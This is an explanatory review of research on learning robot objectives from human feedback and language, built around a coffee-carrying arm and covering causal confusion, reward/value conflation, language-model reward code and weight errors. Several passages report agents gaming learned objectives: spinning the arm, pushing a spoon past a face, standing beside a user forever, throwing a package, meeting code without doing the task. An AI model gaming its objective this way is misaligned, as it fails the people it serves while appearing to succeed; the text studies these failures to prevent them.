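| 0, 1 | 10 | 4 |

If Ana cares only about the laptop, the first row is correct. But software that divides the credit equally between the two features would make the arm move slowly over the keyboard. More clips of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The robot needs a clip in which the arm moves either slowly over the laptop or quickly around it.

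Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned objective rewards something that merely accompanied what the person wanted. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They generated the comparisons from each task's built-in objective, so they knew what the robot should have learned. For each task, they trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on new ones. They then trained a robot to maximise the score the network gave it.

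| Task | Correct predictions of unseen comparisons | Success with the learned objective | Success with the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned objective scored the behaviour of the robot trained on it higher than that of a robot trained on the true objective, so the robots had not simply failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In the reaching task, for example, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with success in the training clips, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

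In the feeding task, most clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The network learned to give higher scores for a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. That difference is zero at the mouth and negative beyond it, so the robot could increase its score by moving the spoon past the person's face. The comparisons used to test the network came from the same kinds of clips as the training data, so they couldn't reveal this problem. It appeared only when the robot searched for the highest score and reached situations the clips hadn't covered.

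Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the network had learned to use a relevant measurement wrongly. Errors in the simulated choices also worsened behaviour in ways that accuracy on validation data didn't reveal. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In another version of the feeding task, removing the food's position from the network's inputs reduced success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true objective succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited inputs, so the missing information had interfered with learning the objective rather than making the task impossible.

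This study used no preferences from people, and its networks received many raw measurements. A coffee arm with three well-chosen features has fewer coincidental patterns to learn. But even a short list can contain two features that always change together, and a test on similar clips won't show which one the preferences depend on.

### Comparisons collected in advance

The risk is greater with offline data, where the robot learns from recorded motions and can't produce new ones to separate features that happen to occur together. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small simulated tasks to study this. In three of them, an agent has to reach a goal while holding a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Agents that go straight to the goal and stop there also end with still water. A learned objective may therefore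 reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to rank the recordings from best to worst. The software picks the recording whose place in the ranking should be most informative, then asks for comparisons until it finds that place. An efficient sorting method can rank 20 recordings with at most 69 answers, and the complete ranking implies the results of all 190 possible comparisons. With the same number of answers, this approach had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. For example, it scored 17.65 on a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning.

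The difference came mainly from how often a training run learned the wrong goal. But the researchers ran each method only five times per task, and they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also used choices with little noise. A wrong answer would do more harm here than in ordinary preference learning, because the software would misplace a recording in the ranking and derive several false comparisons from it. If the water is still in every good recording and in no bad one, even a perfect ranking can't show that stillness doesn't matter.

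### Rewarding a step on the way

People may also prefer a motion because of what they expect to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed how badly a robot can behave if its software mistakes that expectation for something the person values in itself. Their example has three states, which can be translated into a coffee service:

- The robot waits for an order, which is worth 0 points per step.
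- It stands beside the person with a full cup, which is worth −1 because it is in the way.
- It hands over the coffee, which is worth M points, and then goes back to waiting.

At each step of waiting, an order arrives with probability ε. Once the robot is beside the person, it can hand over the cup or stay where it is. The person wants the highest average reward per step over unlimited time.

If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a robot that always hands over the coffee waits 15 steps on average, then spends one step beside the person and one on the handover. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. A robot that stands beside the person forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

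Suppose the learned objective gives 2 points for each step the robot stands beside the person, instead of −1. Under that objective, handing over the coffee earns 22 points every 17 steps, or 1.29 per step, while staying beside the person earns 2 per step. The robot therefore never hands over the coffee, even though its objective still gives 20 points for doing so.

This mistake is easy to make because standing there with a full cup has a high value. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the reward expected from that state onwards. With these numbers, standing beside the person has a value 16.8 points higher than waiting for an order. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned objective conflates reward and value if it is a weighted average of the two, apart from any shift or change of scale. In this example, a mixture with about 13% value is enough to make the robot stay put. The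 paper's first theorem shows more generally that, for any fixed minimum share of value, however small, the robot gets the worst possible average when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The mixture can arise from ordinary comparisons. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends. Standard software assumes that they add up only the rewards they see. Let two one-step clips start in the same state, s₀, and end in s₁ and s₁′. The person compares r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′), where r is the reward and V is the value. The first term is the same on both sides, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two values. The software tries to explain the choice as a difference in reward, and so it learns

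r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

Here r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the software learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the robot then stands beside the person forever if M is above about 1.08.

The result depends on several assumptions. With longer clips, rewards inside the clip also affect the choice, so the software learns some combination of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to cause severe problems too, but they acknowledge that real learned objectives probably won't fit their exact definition of a mixture. The problem wouldn't arise if people judged only the rewards in the clip, as the standard software assumes, but that seems unlikely. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot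 looking for treasure, where every step carries a small penalty. A person may sensibly prefer two steps towards the treasure to one step into a dead end, although the two steps carry a larger total penalty.

People might instead judge how good each action is compared with the best one available, which researchers call its advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But Knox and colleagues also found that robots did poorly when the software had learned only an approximate advantage. Using advantages to work out what the person ultimately wants also requires the person's beliefs to be correct. If the person wrongly believes that the dead end is a short cut, the software may conclude that they like being there.

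Marklund and Van Roy propose that the software should learn the reward and the person's estimate of value as two separate functions. They prove that this recovers the right goals even when the person is wrong about what will happen next, provided that the person's choices between clips are consistent with some picture of the future and that any one clip affects that picture only temporarily. The method also works for people who judge only the rewards in the clip, since their value estimate is zero everywhere. But it needs suitable comparisons. In the one-step comparison above, r(s₀) cancels out, so even this method would learn nothing about the reward.

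A robot that serves coffee all day has more opportunity to linger at a useful halfway point than an arm that makes one short trip of fixed length. According to Marklund and colleagues, the problem becomes severe when the robot can't often repeat what people want but can easily stay in a state that usually leads to it. They point to a 2018 Atari experiment in which a learned objective rewarded progress towards a key, and the agent stayed at the top of a ladder. Their other evidence consists of theorems and hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show how often people's comparisons would cause this failure in a home robot.

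### Asking why a person prefers a motion

If a choice doesn't show which feature decided it, the robot can ask. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two examples they prefer, which features mattered, and which example is better on each of those features. The software infers that the features a person didn't mention made no difference to the choice, so it can swap the values of those features between the two examples and keep the person's answer.

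Ana prefers the slow path around the laptop to the quick path over it, and says the laptop is why. The software adds an invented comparison in which she prefers a quick path around the laptop to a slow path over it. Her original choice requires 5θ_laptop + 5θ_slow to be positive. The invented one requires 5θ_laptop − 5θ_slow to be positive, so the laptop weight must be larger than the slowness weight. This rules out both of the incorrect rows in the earlier table. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 additional comparisons.

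Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people recruited online, 12 for each of three kinds of question. The participants compared pictures of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, shape and smell, using rules they had been taught for calculating how tasty each mushroom was. Each person answered 30 questions. The full method, with reasons and feature-level answers, learned accurate objectives from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered.

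Participants who gave reasons didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer, than those who only compared mushrooms. Participants who compared features without giving reasons found the task harder and took longer. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. It also measured whether people could report preferences the researchers had assigned to them, whereas Ana would first have to know what bothered her about the robot's motion.

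Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant brings back the problem with demonstrations. Ana may mention only the laptop because she takes it for granted that the cup should stay level. If the two motions also differ in tilt, the software may generate a comparison in which she prefers a tilted cup far from the laptop to a level one near it. If she wouldn't make that choice, the false comparison would lower the weight on uprightness. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appeared in the original pair, but those values can still include a tilt that causes a spill.

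In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) object that Peng and colleagues' method needs a list of features designed in advance. Their own method accepts a free-form reason, such as "it avoids collisions". A language encoder turns the reason into a direction in the space the software uses to represent motions. The software splits each motion's score into a part that lies along this direction and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to explain the person's choice.

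Hwang and colleagues offer two ways to handle the rest of the score. In the first, the software pushes the unexplained parts of the two scores to be equal, which is close to assuming that nothing else mattered. In the second, it only pushes for the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. The second seems safer for someone like Ana because it allows for reasons she didn't mention.

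The researchers tested the method on a simulated task in which the preferred object was always large and always the same colour during training. When they swapped the colours, objectives learned with reasons predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as those learned with the other methods tested. In a separate set of simulated tasks, robots trained with the method performed up to twice as well on a task for which they had received no comparisons.

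## Does it help to let a language model turn a user's words into features and weights?

When a user pushes a robot to correct how it carries a cup of coffee, it can be unclear whether the problem was the cup's height, tilt or speed. A user who says "keep the coffee away from my laptop" names the relevant feature, but the sentence doesn't include the numbers that an objective needs. Researchers now use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write program code, to turn such sentences into features. In some systems, the model also chooses the weights.

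### From a sentence to a score

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), one language model described the requested motion in detail, and a second set the parameters of the objective from its own knowledge of such motions. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model wrote the objective as program code from a description of the goal. Later systems follow roughly the same steps. They interpret the user's sentence, name the features, write code to measure them, choose weights, and then plan a path or train the robot. A system given the coffee sentence can make a mistake at any of these steps.

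"The coffee" might mean the cup or only the hot liquid. If it means only the liquid, the robot can carry an empty cup over the laptop. If two laptops are on the table, the software also has to identify which one belongs to the speaker.

The user hasn't mentioned keeping the cup level, because people take that for granted. If the language model lists only distance from the laptop as a feature, the robot has no reason to keep the cup level on the way round. The generated code is also limited to what the robot's sensors and software report. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. For example, if the robot can't tell how full the cup is, no code can make the detour depend on it.

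"Away" then has to become a number. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's feature list in response to typed corrections. Its instructions to the language model include example code for distance from a book, with a margin of 0.4 (presumably metres). At each step of the path, the code adds the amount by which the robot's hand is inside that margin, and outside the margin it adds nothing. A negative weight on this total keeps the hand away. If the language model copies the pattern for the laptop, four invented paths might get these totals:

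| Closest horizontal distance between hand and laptop | Feature total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

The last two paths tie, so a user who wants a distance of 0.6 can't get it by changing the laptop weight. Someone would have to change the margin, and the user may not know it exists. The example code also ignores height, so a cup just above the keyboard counts the same as one held high over it.

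The sentence contains even less information about the weights. Suppose Ana would accept a slight tilt to get the cup further from the laptop, and Ben wouldn't. They might both give the robot the same instruction, and a language model with only those words has no basis for giving them different weights. It has to guess the weights from general knowledge, and the guess can be badly wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote an objective for a simulated walking robot and named the right three quantities: forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a fault in that task. As a result, it rewarded the robot for not walking. The researchers deliberately left the formula unrevised, so this example shows that a first attempt can fail this way, but not how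 often that happens.

Finally, the robot plans a path or learns one by trial and error. If the learning fails, the user sees the wrong behaviour and may rephrase a request that the language model had translated correctly.

### What users and roboticists thought of the results

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (*ROSETTA*, ICLR 2026) divided the translation from a user's words to an objective into three steps and asked roboticists to rate each one. In the first step, grounding, a language model rewrites the user's request in full, using images of the robot's last attempt and the user's earlier requests. When one user said "no, get it to the center", the system inferred that the robot had failed to push a ball to the centre of a target and should try again, still starting further back as the user had asked before. In the staging step, a language model plans which intermediate results to reward.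 In the coding step, another language model writes the objective as code. The robot trains on several versions of the code in simulation, and the user watches videos of the results and picks one.

The language model supplies many of the numbers itself. When a user said the robot was "way too fast", the code subtracted 0.5 points whenever the robot's speed exceeded 0.02, although the user had given neither number.

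People hired through the freelance site Upwork made 116 requests in 35 sequences. The robot's tasks included pushing a ball, stacking cubes and putting objects in a drawer. The table gives the roboticists' average ratings as percentages, followed by the share of requests after which users were more satisfied than before.

| | Short tasks (80 requests) | Long tasks (36 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 95.7% | 80.0% |
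| Staging | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Coding | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| All three steps combined | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Users more satisfied | 84.8% | 88.8% |

The combined figure comes from multiplying the three ratings, because a mistake at any step can spoil the objective. But multiplying the averages in the table gives only 71% for short tasks and 60% for long ones. This may be partly because the same requests tended to get low ratings at more than one step. The researchers also left out requests that the roboticists found hard to interpret, which are the ones where a language model is most likely to guess.

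Across all the tasks, users were more satisfied after 86% of their requests, while the roboticists' combined rating was 78%. The gap between these figures means little because they measure different things. Users had chosen the best of several videos, and they reported that the robot had improved, not that its behaviour was now right. They saw its behaviour in only one scene, while the roboticists read the code that would govern it in others.

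When a request had unusual phrasing, the system sometimes ignored most of it and returned the previous objective almost unchanged. The robot then met the code's definition of success without doing what the user had asked. One user wanted the robot to push a ball across the table instead of picking it up. The language model included the right feature, a penalty for opening the gripper, but gave it too little weight. The bonus for finishing outweighed the penalty, so the robots with high success rates picked the ball up anyway. The user preferred a robot that pushed the ball gently and never reached the target.

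Mistakes can also carry over from one request to the next, because the language model reads the previous code before writing the new version. In one case, it wrongly set a target 0.1 metres above an apple. The robot happened to succeed anyway, but the next version kept the error, and the robot never lowered its gripper far enough to pick up the apple.

Srivastava and colleagues compared their system with Text2Reward and with Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model revises its code after seeing training statistics. After a single round, users were clearly more satisfied with the new system when they had changed what they wanted. When they were only correcting how the robot performed the same task, they were similarly satisfied with all three systems. The researchers had asked users to avoid requesting several goals at once. The coffee arm always has several goals, so these results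 provide little evidence about whether a language model can choose the ratios between them.

### Five corrections about a cup of coffee

These failures suggest using the user's words to choose the features and other evidence to set the weights. In FLEX, for example, a language model can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or remove an irrelevant one after each correction. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

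In the tests of FLEX, a simulated arm carries a full cup of coffee in a sequence of scenes. The user wants to protect all electronic devices from spills but never says so directly, and begins with a mistake.

| Objects on the table | User's correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add closeness to the bowl |
| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance from the laptop |
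| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl feature |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None yet |
| Phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden "laptop" to all electronics |

In the fourth scene, the arm avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The user sees nothing wrong, and the fault appears when the laptop is gone. A satisfied user in a study like the one by Srivastava and colleagues could likewise have missed a fault that appears only when the scene changes.

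FLEX learned the right objective after one or two corrections and kept performing well on all five scenes. The alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated. One could only add features, so it could not remove the bowl. Another listed every feature it could generate and then removed those that seemed irrelevant. A third had the language model write a complete new list each time. In separate tests in a simple grid world, this last approach scored from 0.64 to 0.99 out of 1, depending on the edits needed, while FLEX scored from 0.91 to 1.

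Over 105 trials of each operation in the grid world, the language model got 8.6% of additions wrong, 5.7% of broadenings and 3.8% of removals. These errors include edits that weren't needed. FLEX runs all three operations after every correction, so if the errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would lead to at least one wrong edit. Given the high scores, many of these errors probably don't affect the robot's behaviour in the scenes tested, but the phone example shows why that isn't entirely reassuring.

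Broadening a feature can change the effect of a weight that nobody has adjusted, because the example code averages over all matching objects. Suppose the two paths from the first example are scored with weights of 1 for uprightness, 0.5 for closeness to the table and 0.8 for distance from electronics. With only the laptop on the table, the path around it scores 16.1 and the path over it scores 14.6. The user then leaves a phone in a far corner, and its distance total is 9 for both paths. The average distance from electronics is now 8 for the path around the laptop and 5.5 for the path over it, so their scores become 16.9 and 17.4, and the robot prefers the path over the laptop. Demonstrations with the phone on the table could correct the weight, but the user has no obvious reason to give any.

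Twelve people recruited through a university then typed their own corrections for a robot carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Five of them had little or no experience with robots. The twelve participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that could only add features on task performance, understanding what they wanted, and avoiding unintended changes. They also rated it significantly higher on understanding than the method that started from a complete list. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly.

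The researchers had assigned the preferences and showed participants the desired motion beside the robot's current one. Participants watched simulations because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the assigned objective by the end of the sequence. The study therefore shows that participants' own wording was good enough to identify the features, but not that participants could have supplied the demonstrations that set the weights.

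Assigned preferences such as protecting electronics from coffee also fit a language model's general knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, a user might want the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop but not from a coffee machine on the same table. FLEX also doesn't use what a user says about how strong a preference is. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can check that it has a laptop feature, but it doesn't raise that feature's weight.

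### Words and demonstrations together

In FLEX, the words come first and the demonstrations follow, whereas *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses each to interpret the other. The task is again to deliver a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot's description of the scene contains 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of its hand, the objects and the person. A neural network trained on a few demonstrations can easily learn a reward that depends on the wrong numbers.

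A language model therefore reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the software adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and applies a penalty if the score changes:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, r is the learned score, s is the original situation, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same situation with noise added to number j. The sum runs over all 19 numbers and every situation in the demonstrations. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark. Setting the numbers marked irrelevant to zero would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove useful information altogether.

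Demonstrations can also clarify the user's words. If the user says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the user probably meant the laptop. If it bends around several things, the language model returns every interpretation that fits the path, and the robot trains on all of them.

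Hwang and colleagues report that their method, tested in simulation and on a real arm, performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learned from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The simulated users wanted the robot to approach something, avoid it or ignore it, with weights of +1, −1 or 0. Tests with these weights show whether the robot learns which features matter and in which direction, but not whether it learns how much each one matters, for example that a laptop matters twice as much as a table.

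The marks also rest on the assumption that whatever people leave unsaid is irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", the correct answer in the paper marks only the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant, so the training pushes the robot to ignore the mug's tilt. This is right for a simulated user who has given tilt a weight of zero, but if the mug holds real coffee, it raises the same problem as Peng and colleagues' method.

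### Objectives made of words

A language model can also judge behaviour directly, so nobody needs to write down features or weights. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this a verbal reward model. The user explains what is good or bad about a few examples. A language model guesses which features the user relied on, suggests others, and asks whether they matter. It then uses the whole conversation to label new behaviour as acceptable or not.

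The researchers tried this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully towards others. More than half of this group were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. In the second study, the other nine chose what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

| How the system learned | Respectful apple picker | Self-driving car |
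|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of one person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The figures are accuracy in predicting each person's labels, adjusted in the first study for the unequal number of examples of each kind. The conversation needed much less data than the network, using four examples in the first study and six in the second. But the network did clearly better on the car task when it had 30 labels. An accuracy of two thirds is also poor for a robot that carries hot coffee.

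Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only two people used the same set. A single objective learned from everyone's labels was no better than guessing. This is a good argument for letting people explain themselves individually. But the language model's suggestions changed some participants' definitions of respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as useful reflection, and it may be. However, participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the conversation predicted their labels better because it captured what they already wanted or because it changed what they wanted.

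In Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, the language model also makes judgements, but it uses them to revise ordinary reward code. It splits an instruction into subtasks and writes the objective as a weighted sum with one term per subtask. After the robot has trained, the model scores each subtask from videos and rewrites the code. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package with both hands. It leaned on the package with its body instead, because the reward for moving forward outweighed the reward for touching the package with its hands. The revised code rewarded forward movement only while both hands were in contact with the package. This removed the trade-off, so nobody had to find the right ratio between the two rewards.

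On four humanoid tasks, the resulting behaviour scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, which had solved the package task by throwing the package. Eureka completed slightly more tasks, however. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82, which was most of the improvement. But another language model gave these scores, and no users took part. Each humanoid task also required eight candidate objectives in each of five rounds, or 40 training runs, which is far too slow for someone waiting for a cup of coffee.

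### A language model in the user's place

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) also use a language model in place of the user. This model acts as the stakeholder, the person or group whose aims the objective should serve, and a second model acts as a facilitator. The two discuss the task, agree on a short list of measurable features, write code for each feature and estimate its likely range. A person can optionally describe what they want.

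The software then generates outcomes by choosing feature totals at random within those ranges, and asks which of two outcomes is better. The two differ in at most two features, so each answer gives information about one trade-off. For the coffee arm, one outcome might have more distance from the laptop but a less upright cup. The software picks pairs for which different weights that fit the earlier answers would still favour different outcomes. Either a person or a language model that has read the person's description could answer.

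With this method, the robot doesn't have to move before it has an objective, and nobody has to judge hundreds of videos. In the tests, the method also produced better objectives than asking a language model to write one directly. Each objective's score shows how closely its ranking of outcomes matched the true objective's ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. On an insulin-dosing task, a language model that wrote the objective with no description of the aims scored 0.16. With a very detailed description, based on the code of the true objective, it scored 0.21. When the language model used that description to answer comparisons instead, the resulting objective scored 0.84. Not every task improved this much, and on one traffic task the method did worse than direct writing when both used a more realistic description. Each score is an average of only three runs.

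The language model seems to have used the description better when it considered one trade-off at a time than when it chose all the weights at once. But the weights still depend on how the model interprets the description. If the user provides none, they reflect the model's assumptions about what such a user would want. No people answered comparisons in these tests, and language models with access to information about the true objective wrote the descriptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could understand the invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

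The same questions could be more useful if the person answered them. Ana and Ben might both type "keep the coffee away from my laptop", and a language model answering for them would have no reason to give them different weights. If they answered for themselves, a question about how much tilt they would accept for more distance would show how their preferences differ. The tests used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones, which is far too many for a person to answer, but an arm with three features should need far fewer.

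## How much does a wrong weight change what the robot does?

The learned weights will rarely match the intended ones exactly, whether the user pushes the coffee arm, demonstrates a motion, compares two motions or types a request. Many of these errors are harmless because the planner uses the weights only to rank trajectories. An error changes the robot's behaviour only if it causes a different trajectory to rank first.

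Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number, as with the doubled weights in the first example, never changes the ranking, but multiplying them by a negative number reverses it. The distance between two lists of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently a robot will behave, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out. Weights of (1, 1) and (100, 100) are far apart but give the same ranking, while (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) are close together but give opposite rankings.

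Weights in different proportions often have the same best trajectory. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give the example of a robot going around an obstacle. Over a wide range of weights, the best path is the tightest one that clears the obstacle. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on keeping the path short is high enough.

### The same error in two rooms

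Suppose the robot minimises a cost instead of maximising a score:

cost = length + w × closeness to the laptop

The user's intended w is 1. In the first room, route A has a length of 1.0 and a closeness of 0.6, and route B has a length of 1.4 and a closeness of 0.1. In the second room, the laptop lies right beside the short route, route C, which has a length of 1 and a closeness of 5.5. Route D has a length of 5 and a closeness of 0.5.

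| Route | Cost at w = 1 (intended) | Cost at w = 0.9 | Cost at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room, A | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| First room, B | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Second room, C | 6.50 | 5.95 | 4.85 |
| Second room, D | 5.50 | 5.45 | 5.35 |

In both rooms the best route changes at w = 0.8. A robot that has learned 0.9 chooses B and D, as the user would want, while one that has learned 0.7 chooses A and C. Its weight is wrong by the same amount in both rooms, but its regret, calculated with the intended weight, is 0.1 in the first and 1.0 in the second.

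A short calculation explains the difference. Call the learned weight w′. The robot chooses A only if A costs no more than B at w′. Moving the weight from w′ to w changes the gap between the two costs by (w − w′) times the difference in closeness. So

regret ≤ |w − w′| × |difference in closeness between the chosen route and the best one|

The limit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in the first room and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in the second. The second factor depends on where the furniture is, so nobody can work out the regret from the weight alone. If several weights are wrong, each adds a similar term to the limit.

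An error in a weight learned in one place carries over to every later task. With a learned weight of 0.7, the robot chooses the wrong route wherever the choice between two routes like these switches at a weight between 0.7 and 1. Even a weight of 0.9 gives the wrong choice in a third room with routes of (1.0, 2.0) and (2.9, 0). The switch there comes at 0.95, so the robot takes the first route, at a cost of 3.0, instead of the second, at 2.9. A user who had watched it choose correctly in the first two rooms would have had no warning, because those choices show only that the weight is above 0.8.

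For a robot that repeats a task all day, crossing a switching point can turn the best behaviour into the worst. In the coffee service based on the example by Marklund and colleagues, the robot stopped serving when its learned objective gave it 2 points per step for standing beside the person. If that reward is ρ points instead, the robot earns (ρ + 20)/17 per step by serving coffee and ρ per step by standing still, so it stops serving once ρ exceeds 1.25. Raising ρ from 1.2 to 1.3 therefore takes the robot from perfect behaviour to never serving coffee.

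### Nearly right weights and poor behaviour

Researchers who test a learning method usually simulate the user, so they know the intended weights. They measure either how close the learned weights are to the intended ones or how well the resulting behaviour scores. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that both kinds of measure can be misleading.

A common measure of the first kind is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

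alignment = θ·θ′ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖)

Here θ is the intended list, θ′ is the learned one, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ as a vector. Alignment is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions, so doubling every weight correctly leaves it unchanged. But the weights (1, 0.7) from the two rooms lead to the wrong route both times, even though their alignment with the intended (1, 1) is 0.985.

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a simulated robot drives along curved paths described by two features, length and jerkiness. The user weights them equally, at 0.5 each. One estimate of these weights gives length 0.4 and jerkiness 0.6, and the other reverses these numbers. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. In one layout, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. When the researchers move the goal, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none. A researcher who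 tested only the original layout would pick the estimate that does worse after the goal moves.

They also prove two worst-case results. If the alignment is less than perfect, the regret has no upper limit. And a robot that earns almost the full reward in its training layout can earn almost none in another. The first result requires tasks in which feature totals can differ without limit, as the inequality above shows. A kitchen is a bounded space, so the regret there has a limit, though it may be high.

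To see how often this matters in less extreme cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for three robot planning problems: driving past people, driving on a road, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The trajectories for the drinks task came from a real robot system, but all the users were simulated. The average correlation between alignment and the reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards in different layouts averaged 0.44 and 0.48 for the two driving problems. For the drinks task it averaged 0.80, but ranged from −0.21 to 1 depending on the user and the layout.

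These figures come from random pairs of weights, not weights a robot had learned, so many of the pairs were far apart. The figures may not apply to estimates that are already nearly right, but they are still a reason to treat some of the earlier results with care. In their twelve-person study, Losey and colleagues measured both the learned weights and the learned path, which is better than measuring only one. But a good path across one table is weak evidence that the robot will take a good path across another.

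### Leaving a feature out

Leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and this can do far more damage than giving it a weight that is too low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They use "robot" for any AI system, and their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of these four. Screen space and attention are limited, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

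Suppose the platform's four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented numbers), giving a true value of 16. Its software then maximises a weighted sum of the attributes.

| Weights on the four attributes | Where the system ends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

Halving two of the four weights leaves the platform's true value only 5% below the best possible. Leaving the same two attributes out puts it 29% below, which is worse than at the start. In that second case, if the software shifts resources evenly, the true value first rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, so an early check would have shown an improvement.

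The true value here is always 20 times the alignment, so alignment predicts it perfectly. The platform can shift its resources by any small amount, so a small error in the weights causes a small change in behaviour. But the robot in the two rooms had to choose between separate routes, and a small error could make it switch from one to another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further. It says that optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push the true value below any level, however low. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

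- The person always wants more of every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up some shared, limited resource, so the system can gain on one by sacrificing another.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or something the person doesn't want.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
- The system keeps optimising the same objective all the way.

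The third assumption holds, for example, if further gains in an attribute are worth less and less compared with what they use up, and a few technical conditions are met. In the platform example, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not increase the software's objective.

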